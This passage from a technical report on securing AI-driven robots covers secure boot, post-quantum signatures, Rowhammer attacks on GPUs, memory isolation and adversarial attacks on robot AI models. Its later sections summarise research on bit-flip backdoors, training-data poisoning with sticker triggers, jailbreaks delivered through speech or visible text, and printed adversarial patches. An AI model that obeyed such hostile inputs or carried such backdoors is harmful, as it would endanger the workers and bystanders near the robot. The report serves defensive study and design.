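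If power fails during an update, a robot with only one copy of its software may never start again. Two firmware slots solve this. The robot runs from slot A while it writes the update to slot B and checks the update's signature, then restarts from B on trial. If the software in B doesn't signal within a set time that it is working, a timer restarts the robot from A. Tesla's entertainment computer also has two copies of its file system. Two slots double the storage needed, so 8 GiB of model and 4 GiB of other software take up 24 GiB.

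The slots don't prevent a robot from restarting at the wrong moment. A robot that restarts in an aisle with a load on its lift blocks the aisle and perhaps an emergency exit, and a medical device that restarts during treatment may cause more harm. The robot should therefore be able to download updates at any time but install them only when it is parked in its dock with no load and enough charge. The server shouldn't be able to override this rule, because an attacker who controlled the server could then restart the whole fleet during a shift.

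Another danger is a partial update, in which the AI computer has new software and the motor controller still has the old. If the new software sends speeds in millimetres per second and the old controller reads them as centimetres per second, the robot will try to drive ten times too fast. The maker can avoid this by releasing all the software as one signed set, which the robot installs completely or not at all.

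### Parts that arrive already compromised

All of these checks depend on the maker starting with trustworthy hardware. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list the ways this can fail, including cloned chips, extra chips a factory makes and sells on the side, and genuine parts that someone has altered or replaced. They also point out that a device full of authentic chips can still be compromised. For example, somebody could solder a small circuit onto the wire between the camera and the AI computer. The circuit runs no software that the start-up process measures, so attestation would show nothing unusual.

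A maker can reduce the risk by buying from authorized distributors and requiring each important component to prove its identity with its own key at start-up. It can also issue only one identity certificate per robot ordered, so that any extra robots the contract factory builds can't join the fleet. Whoever burns the fuses decides which software the robot will trust, so the maker should read them back from finished robots at its own site.

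Inspecting a sample is likely to find tampering only if it is common. If someone has altered 1% of the control boards in a large delivery and the maker takes 50 apart, the chance of finding at least one altered board is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The maker would have to inspect 299 boards for a 95% chance, and these figures assume that the inspector always recognizes an altered board. An attacker who targets a single customer might alter only one robot, which sampling will almost certainly miss. Changes inside a chip are even harder to find, because the inspector may have to grind the chip down layer by layer, which destroys it even if it is unaltered. It is safest to assume that some tampering will get through.

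### Why a change of cryptography is hard

Most devices check their firmware with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one and use it to sign any firmware. Post-quantum signature schemes should withstand this attack. The main one is ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hash-based schemes such as SLH-DSA and LMS rely only on hash functions.

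A robot may be unable to change the signature scheme used in its first boot check. The chip's fuses can hold a fingerprint of any kind of key, but the code in ROM can check only the schemes built into it. Espressif (2026), a maker of small wireless chips, describes a hybrid design for the ESP32 that has this limitation. The boot loader requires both an ML-DSA signature and an elliptic-curve one on the main software, but the ROM still checks the boot loader with the older method alone. Anyone who could forge the older signature and write to the chip's storage could install a boot loader that skips the ML-DSA check.

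Two pieces of news have made this choice more urgent. One of Anthropic's AI models found a quantum attack on the structured lattices behind ML-DSA, which Anthropic shared with outside cryptographers in November 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as each structured component gets larger. ML-DSA keeps that size fixed at 256 and gains strength by adding components. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break its weakest version with this attack.

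The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but it can't yet say whether the improvements will threaten ML-DSA in practice. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, using the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises companies that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a hurried change may introduce mistakes. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

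On 2 December US agencies also announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems already in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the British agency's technology chief, who called the discovery new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work. He declined to name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

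The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive US government networks to find and remove several older cryptographic methods, including some widely used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency didn't say anyone had broken them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from what the NSA left off its approved list that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. He thinks 3,072-bit RSA and the larger curve P-384 may serve as stopgaps, and sees no new concern about ML-DSA. This is one engineer's inference, but a robot maker would be unwise to burn a 256-bit elliptic-curve key into fuses this winter.

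If he is right, one forged signature would work on every robot of a model that relies on such a key. Makers with robots already in service can have the installed software require an ML-DSA signature before it accepts an update. That stops an attacker who has access only to the update channel, but not one who can write directly to the storage chip. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable trust anchor remains, and removing the anchor from these robots may require a new circuit board. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warns that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to costly hardware replacement.

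For a new robot, hash-based signatures are the most cautious choice for the ROM. The lattice attack exploits a structure that hash functions don't have. Nobody has named the algorithms affected by the undisclosed discovery, so outsiders can't completely rule out that hash functions are among them. But secure boot already depends on hash functions for its fingerprints and its log, so a hash-based signature adds no new mathematical assumption.

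An LMS key can sign only a fixed number of times, for instance 1,024, and using one of its internal one-time keys twice may let an attacker forge a signature. SLH-DSA doesn't require the signer to track used keys, but its signatures take up between 7,856 and 49,856 bytes, compared with 4,627 for the strongest version of ML-DSA and 64 for a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature. All of these sizes are negligible next to an 8 GiB model.

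Speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid post-quantum secure boot. In *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on the NXP i.MX95 Cortex-M7*, Ishikiriyama (2026) found that a small processor core took 5.25 milliseconds to check the strongest ML-DSA signature and start the software. The figure comes from the company that sells the boot loader. Suitable hardware is also on sale. Ivezic (2026), in *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs*, reports on programmable chips with ML-DSA in the root of trust, and Google (2025) says that OpenTitan supports secure boot with SLH-DSA.

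### A ten-year plan for the warehouse robot

Suppose the maker chooses a processor whose ROM can check LMS signatures and whose fuses can hold four root-key fingerprints and a 64-bit rollback counter. The root key signs only the first boot loader. That boot loader contains the public keys for everything else and requires both an ML-DSA and a hash-based signature on each file, so someone who broke only ML-DSA couldn't forge any of those files. But the ROM checks the boot loader with LMS alone. Someone who broke that hash-based scheme could forge a boot loader that skips the ML-DSA check, so the whole plan still depends on hash functions.

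| Key | Where it is | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Four root keys | Offline, at two sites | None, but three are spares |
| Release keys for robot software | Signing hardware, two approvals | Every two years |
| Model keys for AI weights | Separate signing hardware | Every two years |
| Safety controller keys | With the safety team | Only after a theft or a broken scheme |
| Identity key | Inside each robot | New certificate every year |

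The separate keys apply the principle of least privilege. Someone who steals the model keys can send the robots a bad model but can't change the speed limit in the safety controller.

A security release every quarter raises the counter 40 times in ten years, which leaves 24 of its 64 fuses for emergencies. Monthly releases would need 120 fuses, so the maker has to decide how often to raise the counter before it buys the chips. Each release goes first to 20 robots in a fleet of 2,000, then to 200 and then to the rest, because a faulty update from the maker can stop a warehouse as effectively as an attack.

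To replace the release keys, the maker signs a new boot loader that contains the new keys and raises the counter so that the old boot loader no longer runs. A robot that has spent three years in storage can still update, because the root key it trusts hasn't changed. If someone steals the root key, the maker sends out a boot loader signed with a spare root key, and this boot loader burns a fuse that cancels the stolen one. Robots that are switched off remain exposed until they receive it. The maker should rehearse this every year on a few robots, since a mistake during a real key change could disable the fleet.

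Government deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography fall within the robot's life. According to Matishak and Martin, a US order of June 2026 requires post-quantum signatures on the government's most important systems by 2031, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems migrated by the end of 2030. Neither deadline necessarily covers a private warehouse, but a customer who supplies the government may ask for the same protection. A robot with these keys would meet that requirement without new hardware.

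If the maker goes bankrupt before 2036, the robots will still accept only updates signed with its key, so nobody will be able to repair a flaw. A contract can require the maker to deposit a spare root key and the source code with a third party, who would release them to a successor. The customer needs to negotiate this before buying the robots, while the maker still wants the sale.

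## Limiting the damage from memory faults and software bugs

Secure boot checks the robot's software and AI model only as the computer loads them. An attacker can still change them later in working memory by flipping bits in the memory chips or exploiting a software bug, and one of the strongest recent attacks did both.

### Why one flipped bit can ruin a neural network

Many neural networks store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent sets the scale. A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 01110 in binary, or 14. The computer subtracts 15 from this to get the power of 2, so the weight is 2⁻¹. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A flip in the last bit of the fraction only changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

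The network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so if a flipped bit makes one weight enormous, that weight can dominate thousands of normal ones and corrupt the results of every later layer. Cosmic rays and ageing chips also flip bits, but rarely ones that cause this much damage, whereas an attacker using Rowhammer can keep trying until a flip does harm.

Some robots store weights as 8-bit integers, which limits the damage from one flip because the value can move by at most half its range, so an attacker may need more flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a real robot failed all 20 trials when 100 chosen flips were emulated in the VLA model controlling it. The most damaging bits were concentrated in the few layers that generate movements. The experimenters set the bits themselves instead of hammering the memory, so the experiment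 did not test how easily an attacker could cause the flips. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes using bit flips alone to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker triggers it.

### How error correction works and where it fails

ECC memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. The common type corrects one wrong bit and detects two. It does this by using only bit patterns that differ from each other in at least four places:

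- If one bit flips, the stored pattern is still closest to the original, so the memory controller restores it.
- If two bits flip, the pattern may be equally far from two valid ones. The controller can tell that something is wrong but not which pattern was right.
- If three bits flip, the pattern may be only one step from a valid but wrong one. The controller then "corrects" it by flipping a fourth bit and reports a successful repair.

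The third case is the most dangerous because the computer continues to run on corrupted data. This case is very rare when errors are random and independent, but Rowhammer flips are neither, because the attacker can keep hammering the same weak cells.

### From GPUHammer to GPUThor

Most neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs). A team at the University of Toronto has published three Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA GPUs in just over a year, each stronger than the one before.

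Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 workstation card. They then ran image-recognition models on the card and shifted each model in memory so that a flip would hit a different weight. They made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. In the worst case, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

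ECC was off in these tests. In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2025). In Lin and colleagues' measurements, ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked a GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. They flipped a bit in one of these records and gained access to everything in the GPU's memory. They copied secret keys and a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in a mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero without changing the weights.

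They then took over the host computer through bugs in NVIDIA's driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. The driver keeps a buffer with room for 16 message blocks, but it relied on the block count sent by the GPU without checking it. The compromised GPU sent a count of 17, and the extra block overwrote the driver's own data. The team used this to gain root access, meaning complete control of the operating system. Two other groups published similar attacks at about the same time, in *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge*.

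Unlike GPUBreach, the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) works even with ECC on. Earlier attacks split their memory accesses evenly between the rows next to the target and decoy rows, which distract the memory chip's built-in defence. GPUThor accesses the rows next to the target much more often. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Taking over an A6000 took 1.1 minutes instead of nearly 22 hours.

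The flips were now dense enough to defeat ECC. Over several days of hammering an A6000 with ECC on, the team caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it "corrected" wrongly. Each detected error crashed the GPU, which happened about once an hour. The one silent error was enough to gain root access, after four days of preparation and an attack that took less than two minutes.

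The attack could succeed even when the card detected an error, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds afterward and the team needed less than one millisecond to change the host's memory. This version of the attack works only if the host's IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) is off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of memory a device may reach, and it is often off by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

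The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the takeover as working on all four cards with ECC on, but the team demonstrated this only on the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable ECC. One card and one silent error are a small sample, but they disprove the assumption that ECC prevents a takeover.

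### Are robots' computers affected?

All three attacks require that the attacker can already run a program on the GPU. That is easy in a cloud data centre that rents the same card to several customers, but it should be much harder in a robot that runs only its maker's software.

Most of the successful tests used workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, though the GeForge team also flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Tom's Hardware. Lin and colleagues found no flips with GPUThor on several newer GDDR6 cards, or on the GDDR6X and HBM2 cards they tried, but they warn that those cards may need a more sophisticated attack. A negative result from one method is weak evidence of safety, since GPUHammer found so few flips in 2025 that ECC seemed sufficient.

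Embedded AI computers generally use LPDDR, a low-power memory also found in phones. NVIDIA lists 128 GB of LPDDR5X for its IGX Thor robot computers, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory* reports that the company's current Jetson modules all use LPDDR5. The GPUThor tests did not include any embedded modules, and there seems to be no published Rowhammer test of the Thor. But Lin and colleagues note that researchers have already flipped bits in LPDDR4 and LPDDR5 by hammering from the main processor, so using a different memory type does not guarantee protection.

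Unlike workstations, embedded modules usually have a GPU that shares its memory with the main processor, so a program on the GPU may be able to disturb the operating system's data directly. Plin, Fauberteau and Nguyen (2025) tried this in *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer with LPDDR4. In five runs of more than 20 hours each, they recorded an average of 1,024 bit flips.

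The researchers found these flips in blocks of 32 neighbouring rows at regular intervals. Rowhammer flips are usually more scattered, so a fault in the graphics software might be part of the explanation, although the researchers could reproduce many of the flips. They didn't take control of the computer, and they say more experiments are needed. The maker should assume the robot's memory is vulnerable until someone tests the exact module.

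NVIDIA seems similarly cautious. Its August 2026 notice covers its embedded processors as well as its graphics cards, according to the US research computing network OSG (2026). NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and isolating workloads. OSG warns its members not to treat ECC as a complete defence.

### Defences against flipped bits

| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss |
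|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECC | Single flips, and double flips in one block | Some triple flips, and harm done before the GPU stops |
| Stronger ECC | More flips in one block | Anything beyond its new limit |
| Weight checksums | Changes to stored weights | Changes to programs or page tables |
| Lockstep processors | A mistake by one processor | Wrong data that both processors read |
| Approved code only | Attackers who need to install their own program | Attackers who exploit a bug in approved code |

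Stronger ECC needs more check bits, which take up memory and bandwidth, so preventing the flips may be better. With per-row activation counting, the memory chip counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before they lose their charge. On the A6000 in the GPUHammer tests, the weakest bit needed about 12,300 activations to flip, so a chip that refreshed the neighbouring rows well before that would have stopped the attack. But the counting has to be built into the memory chip, so a maker can't add it to a robot already in service.

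A checksum is a short number calculated from the weights. A program can recalculate it later to see whether the weights have changed. Reading 8 GiB of weights at the Thor's full memory speed of 273 GB per second takes about 31 milliseconds, so one check per second would use about 3% of the bandwidth, but the robot can travel two metres between checks. If the layers that generate movements make up 1% of the model, checking only those layers takes 0.3 milliseconds and can be repeated ten times a second.

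GPUBreach ruined the model's accuracy by changing library code rather than weights, so checksums on the weights would not have detected it. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory can also replace the checksums, unless a separate processor stores them and does the comparison.

Lockstep, the constant comparison of two processors running the same instructions, protects well against a glitch in one of them. It can't catch a flipped bit in memory that both read, because both will calculate the same wrong answer, so the memory also needs error-correcting codes (ECC). Adding a second GPU to run in lockstep would add a lot of cost, heat and weight, so makers mostly use lockstep in small safety processors.

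NVIDIA's Thor chip includes a "Functional Safety Island" with redundant processors and its own memory, power supply and clocks, which should keep the island working through many faults in the rest of the chip. NVIDIA describes the main chip's protection against random hardware failures as compatible with safety integrity level 2 and the island's with level 3. Neither level measures how well the hardware would withstand someone deliberately hammering the memory.

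Barring untrusted code is the cheapest of these defences for a robot with a fixed job, and probably the most effective. The maker signs every program that may use the GPU and leaves out web browsers, customer scripts and other ways to run new code. An attacker then has to find a bug in approved software before attempting Rowhammer.

### Memory-safe languages and CHERI

In C and C++, the languages of most drivers and operating systems, a program can write past the end of a buffer or use memory it has already released. The overflow in NVIDIA's driver was one such bug. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. The compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and the program checks for the rest as it runs. In Rust's ordinary mode, trying to write the 17th block would have stopped the driver before it overwrote its data.

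Google has reported that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its engineers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code in place, since many of its bugs have usually been fixed already. The robot's maker could likewise start by using a memory-safe language for new code that handles outside data, such as network messages and camera images. Drivers written in Rust, one such language, still need some "unsafe" code to access hardware directly, and Rust can't stop a programmer from setting the wrong speed limit.

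CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, changes the processor to protect existing C and C++ code. An ordinary pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which also contains the bounds of the memory it covers and permissions such as "read" or "write". A hidden tag bit shows that the capability is genuine.

The processor checks a capability's tag, bounds and permissions at every access. A program can make a capability narrower but never wider, and if it writes ordinary data over one, the processor clears the tag, so an attacker can't forge a pointer to someone else's data. If NVIDIA's driver had used a capability for 16 blocks, the processor would have stopped it from copying 17. This assumes that the blocks and the driver's own data had separate bounds, which programmers may have to request when both are part of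 one larger structure.

Capabilities take up twice as much memory as 64-bit pointers. In early tests on Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, a standard set of programs ran about 15% slower. Engineers estimated that an improved design could reduce this to about 2% or 3%. Most code needs little change. Researchers who adapted about six million lines of desktop software changed 0.026% of the lines. CHERI doesn't prevent Rowhammer, though. A flipped bit could alter the bounds of a stored capability and leave its tag intact, so a CHERI computer still needs ECC.

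The main obstacle for a robot maker is the limited choice of CHERI chips. The first commercial designs are mostly small microcontrollers, such as SCI Semiconductor's ICENI family, and the Thor's main processor uses ordinary Arm cores without CHERI. A maker could consider a CHERI microcontroller for the wireless link or motor electronics, but will probably have to rely on other protections for the AI computer.

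### Isolating programs from each other

Some bugs will remain, so the operating system should isolate a compromised program from the rest of the system. In Linux, drivers usually run inside the kernel with full privileges, so one bug in a graphics driver could give an attacker control of the whole computer. A separation kernel is much smaller than the Linux kernel. It divides the computer into partitions and lets them communicate only through channels the designer has set up.

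The best-known example of such a small kernel is seL4. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent on the proof tools. Later proofs showed that, with a suitable configuration, the kernel keeps partitions from altering or reading each other's data. All of these proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, so their guarantees may no longer hold if Rowhammer flips a bit in memory.

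DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and confined the camera software to a Linux partition. In 2015 they gave professional hackers full control of that partition and six weeks to break out of it, but the hackers couldn't. The experiment involved no neural network and no attacks on memory chips, but it is still good evidence that isolation can protect a complex machine from one compromised component.

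Commercial systems offer a similar structure without seL4's proofs. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* describes an operating system for the IGX Thor that runs each driver and service as a separate program. QNX, which sells the system, claims that this prevents a fault in one program from spreading to safety-critical programs. It also cites certification up to safety integrity level 3, but such certificates mainly concern accidental failures.

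Isolation also has to cover devices such as cameras, network cards and GPUs, which can often write to memory without going through the main processor. An IOMMU limits which memory these devices can access. The GeForge attack works only when the IOMMU is off, according to The Hacker News. GPUBreach worked with it on because the GPU wrote only to buffers it was allowed to use, and the driver then trusted the data in them. Lin and colleagues recommend that drivers treat everything from the GPU as untrusted and check its length and values before using it.

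### Authenticated messages in ROS 2

A program that can't reach the motor software's memory may still be able to send it a false speed command, because the motor software in an ordinary ROS 2 installation can't tell who sent a message. ROS 2's optional security functions fix this by giving each program its own key and a signed list of the message channels it may use. Other programs reject its messages on any channel that isn't on the list.

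These functions are off by default, so the maker has to turn them on and also choose the "enforce" setting, because the permissive one lets a program without valid keys start unprotected. The battery monitor from the discussion of least privilege would then have permission to publish only the battery's state. Encrypting and checking messages takes some computing time, so the maker should measure the delay on the finished robot.

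Authentication doesn't check whether a command is sensible, so an attacker who takes over the route planner can send false speed commands with valid signatures. The motor software should also check that each command is recent and within limits. If commands expire after 100 milliseconds, a robot at full speed travels at most 20 centimetres on an old command before it starts to brake.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

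A trusted execution environment aims to protect a program even from the operating system, usually by having the processor isolate the program's memory and, on servers, encrypt it. A robot maker might use one to hide its AI model or store keys. In 2025 several teams showed that this does little to stop someone who can open the machine.

*Battering RAM*, by researchers in Leuven and Birmingham, defeated protections from both Intel and AMD using a circuit board costing about $50, placed between a server's processor and its DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail*, by a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended such attacks to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The team extracted attestation keys, so a computer could falsely report that it was running protected software. Both attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the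 same address into the same text, which an attacker can recognize or replace with an old copy.

Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are designed to resist. That may be reasonable for a server in a locked data centre, but not for a robot, which many people can open during its service life. Robots often use Arm's TrustZone, which separates a secure area from the rest of the software but doesn't by itself encrypt memory. Soldered memory chips are harder to tap than the plug-in modules in these experiments, but the Berlin researchers who attacked Tesla's computers had no trouble working on circuit boards.

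Before relying on a trusted execution environment, the maker should ask the chip company in writing which attacks the environment is not designed to stop. It can still help against malicious software on the robot, but the identity key is safer in the separate security chip.

### Choices for the warehouse robot

Suppose the maker builds the robot around an IGX Thor. The maker keeps ECC and the IOMMU on and asks NVIDIA for Rowhammer test results for the exact memory chips used. The GPU runs only signed programs. Customers who want to add their own software have to run it on a separate computer that can request jobs from the robot but can't control the motors.

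NVIDIA supports running Linux and QNX side by side on the Thor, each in its own virtual machine. The AI model and camera software can run in Linux, while a small program in QNX checks their speed commands and passes them on. The maker writes this program in Rust. The safety controller remains outside the Thor, on a microcontroller with lockstep processors and its own ECC memory. NVIDIA puts a suitable type of microcontroller on its carrier board, not on the Thor module, so a maker that designs its own carrier board has to add one.

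The safety island recalculates the checksums of the movement layers ten times a second and those of the whole model once a second, and compares them with reference values in its own memory. If a checksum doesn't match, the robot stops and reloads the model from signed storage. The maker would have to test whether the island can read the data fast enough for these checks.

The robot also reports corrected memory errors to the fleet server. An occasional error is normal, but hundreds in an hour may mean that someone is hammering the memory. Lin and colleagues found that the counter on their card became unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the robot should respond to the first sharp rise by returning to its dock and refusing new jobs. An attacker could exploit this rule to take robots out of service, and a failing memory chip could also trigger it. The maker needs a spare module and someone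 who can fit it, because restarting the robot won't repair a faulty chip or remove a bug that let the attacker in.

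## Making AI models withstand manipulated inputs and training data

Signatures, checksums and isolation are well-understood ways to keep the robot's AI model exactly as the maker released it. The printed patch from the threat analysis still works because it exploits mistakes that the unaltered model already makes, and nobody yet knows how to remove them all.

### How an adversarial example arises

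During training, a program adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss:

*maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every value in δ between −ε and +ε*

In this formula, L is the loss, f is the model, x is the image, y is the correct answer and δ is the attacker's change. ε limits the size of the change. Researchers often set it to 4/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, a change people rarely notice.

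An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of them by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 4/255 and lowers the others by the same amount, the total moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.06. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate which way to move each value.

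In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small region. The attacker also has to find a pattern that still works when the distance, angle and lighting change.

Attackers without the weights can try many inputs and watch the outputs, or design the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Keeping the weights secret helps, but it helps less if the maker started from an open model that anyone can download.

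### Sensors, instructions and training data

Some attacks falsify the sensor's measurements. A laser can add phantom obstacles to a LiDAR's measurements, which usually just stops the robot. Researchers have also used lasers to hide real obstacles, which is more dangerous. Some newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false echoes harder to produce.

GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and most civilian receivers can't check who sent them. A nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites and shift the position the receiver calculates. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas steered a large yacht off course this way, with the owner's permission. The warehouse robot works indoors and doesn't need GPS, but a delivery robot or drone should compare its GPS position with its other sensors.

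Cameras have similar weaknesses. *AD²* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to disturb the motion sensors that steady a camera, which blurs the picture. Another attack uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips to the image on its way to the computer. Authenticated messages don't help, because the software would sign the false image as if it were real.

A robot that takes instructions in words can also receive hostile ones. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), points out that VLA models inherit the weaknesses of the language model they contain. One of these is the jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The robot dog at the Black Hat conference attacked a person in response to speech alone, which shows that such attacks can work on real hardware. Hostile text may also come through the camera, from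 a sign or a label on a box. The warehouse robot can avoid most of these attacks by accepting only a fixed list of jobs from the fleet server and treating any words it sees as part of the image, not as instructions.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model is trained on, before the model controls a robot. Most vision-language-action (VLA) models learn by imitation. For each recorded image and instruction, training raises the probability that the model will choose the same action as the human demonstrator. If some recordings pair a certain sticker with the wrong action, the model learns a backdoor, which makes it take that action when it sees the sticker. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a traffic-sign model to read stop signs as speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a small sticker on them.

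Li and colleagues note that the trigger can also be a position of the robot's own joints, so camera images may show nothing suspicious. They regard the supply of training data as a weakness of VLA models in particular. One widely used collection contains about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, gathered at 21 institutions, so a robot maker can hardly check every recording.

### What attackers achieved on robots in 2026

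Most published attacks on VLA models were tested on robot arms that pick up objects on a table. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) printed an 18 cm square patch and placed it in view of an arm running OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who has partial access to the model and sees only the beginning of the task. The patch lowered the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials for each figure.

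In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. They 3D-printed a ball with a 3 cm radius and covered it with a pattern that took about a week to compute. On a real two-armed robot, the ball cut the success of two vision-language-action (VLA) models by more than half. They compared the ball with no ball at all, so part of the drop may come from having any unfamiliar object on the table.

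Han, Yao and colleagues measured that effect in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026). In their simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with nothing added to the scene, 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view, and 86.0% with a picture they had altered using only the model's predicted actions. The altered pictures look natural, so a worker might not notice anything odd. In a demonstration, a real robot arm froze when the printed picture came into view and resumed moving when they removed it.

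| Attack | Setting | Attacker's knowledge | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, first task | Real arm | Part of the model | 72% | 12% |
| Printed patch, second task | Real arm | Part of the model | 58% | 8% |
| Patterned ball, RDT model | Real robot, five tasks | Outputs only | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Patterned ball, π0 model | Real robot, five tasks | Outputs only | 60.2% | 28.4% |
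| Natural-looking patch, OpenVLA | Simulation | Predicted actions only | 76.5% | 14.0% |

These robots often fail even without an attack, and a maker couldn't sell a warehouse robot that failed a quarter of its jobs. A more reliable model might resist attacks better, but that would need testing. The experiments also mostly count unfinished tasks, and an arm that freezes or drops a bottle doesn't necessarily endanger anyone.

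Still, they suggest that the threat analysis underrated the feasibility of the patch attack. It assumed an expert (6 points) working for up to a month (4), but Wang, Han and colleagues computed each patch in less than a minute on one powerful GPU. If a proficient attacker (3) could follow a published method within a week (1), the total would fall from 17 to 11. The attack would then have high feasibility, and its risk value would rise from 3 to 4.

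### What happened with production cars

The best evidence about commercial products comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues' *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (September 2024), which tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Between them, the cars had five sign-reading functions, two for stop signs and three for speed limits. The team tried six attack patterns on each function, making 30 combinations, and drove past each sign three times. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns using public models.

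Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, and both made the same car miss a stop sign on all three drives. These attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% when their inventors transferred them from one academic model to another.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the cars, after detecting a sign for one second, kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognize it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the sign stays hidden in only 35% of drives (0.9¹⁰). An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance overall (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

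Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that missed the stop signs had this memory and the car without it resisted every attack. The team also drove at only 5 miles per hour, in bright sunshine, and an attacker with a copy of a car's model would probably do better. The study therefore shows that attack success rates in academic studies are a poor guide to finished products, but not that cars are safe from a well-informed attacker.

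Tests of more recent attacks on driving models leave the same gap. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that, in tests on recorded drives, a patch raised the share of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one AI driving planner. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car displays changing patches that lead the self-driving car behind it to a destination the attacker chooses. Those tests used a simulator and a small model car.

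A vehicle can sometimes behave normally despite errors in one component. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time without changing how the complete driving system behaved. It also cites patches on the road that made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react. A maker therefore has to test the finished machine, because testing the model alone may overstate or understate the risk.

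### Adversarial training and its cost

The most studied defence is to train the model on attacks. For every training image, a program first searches for the most harmful change within the limit, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image:

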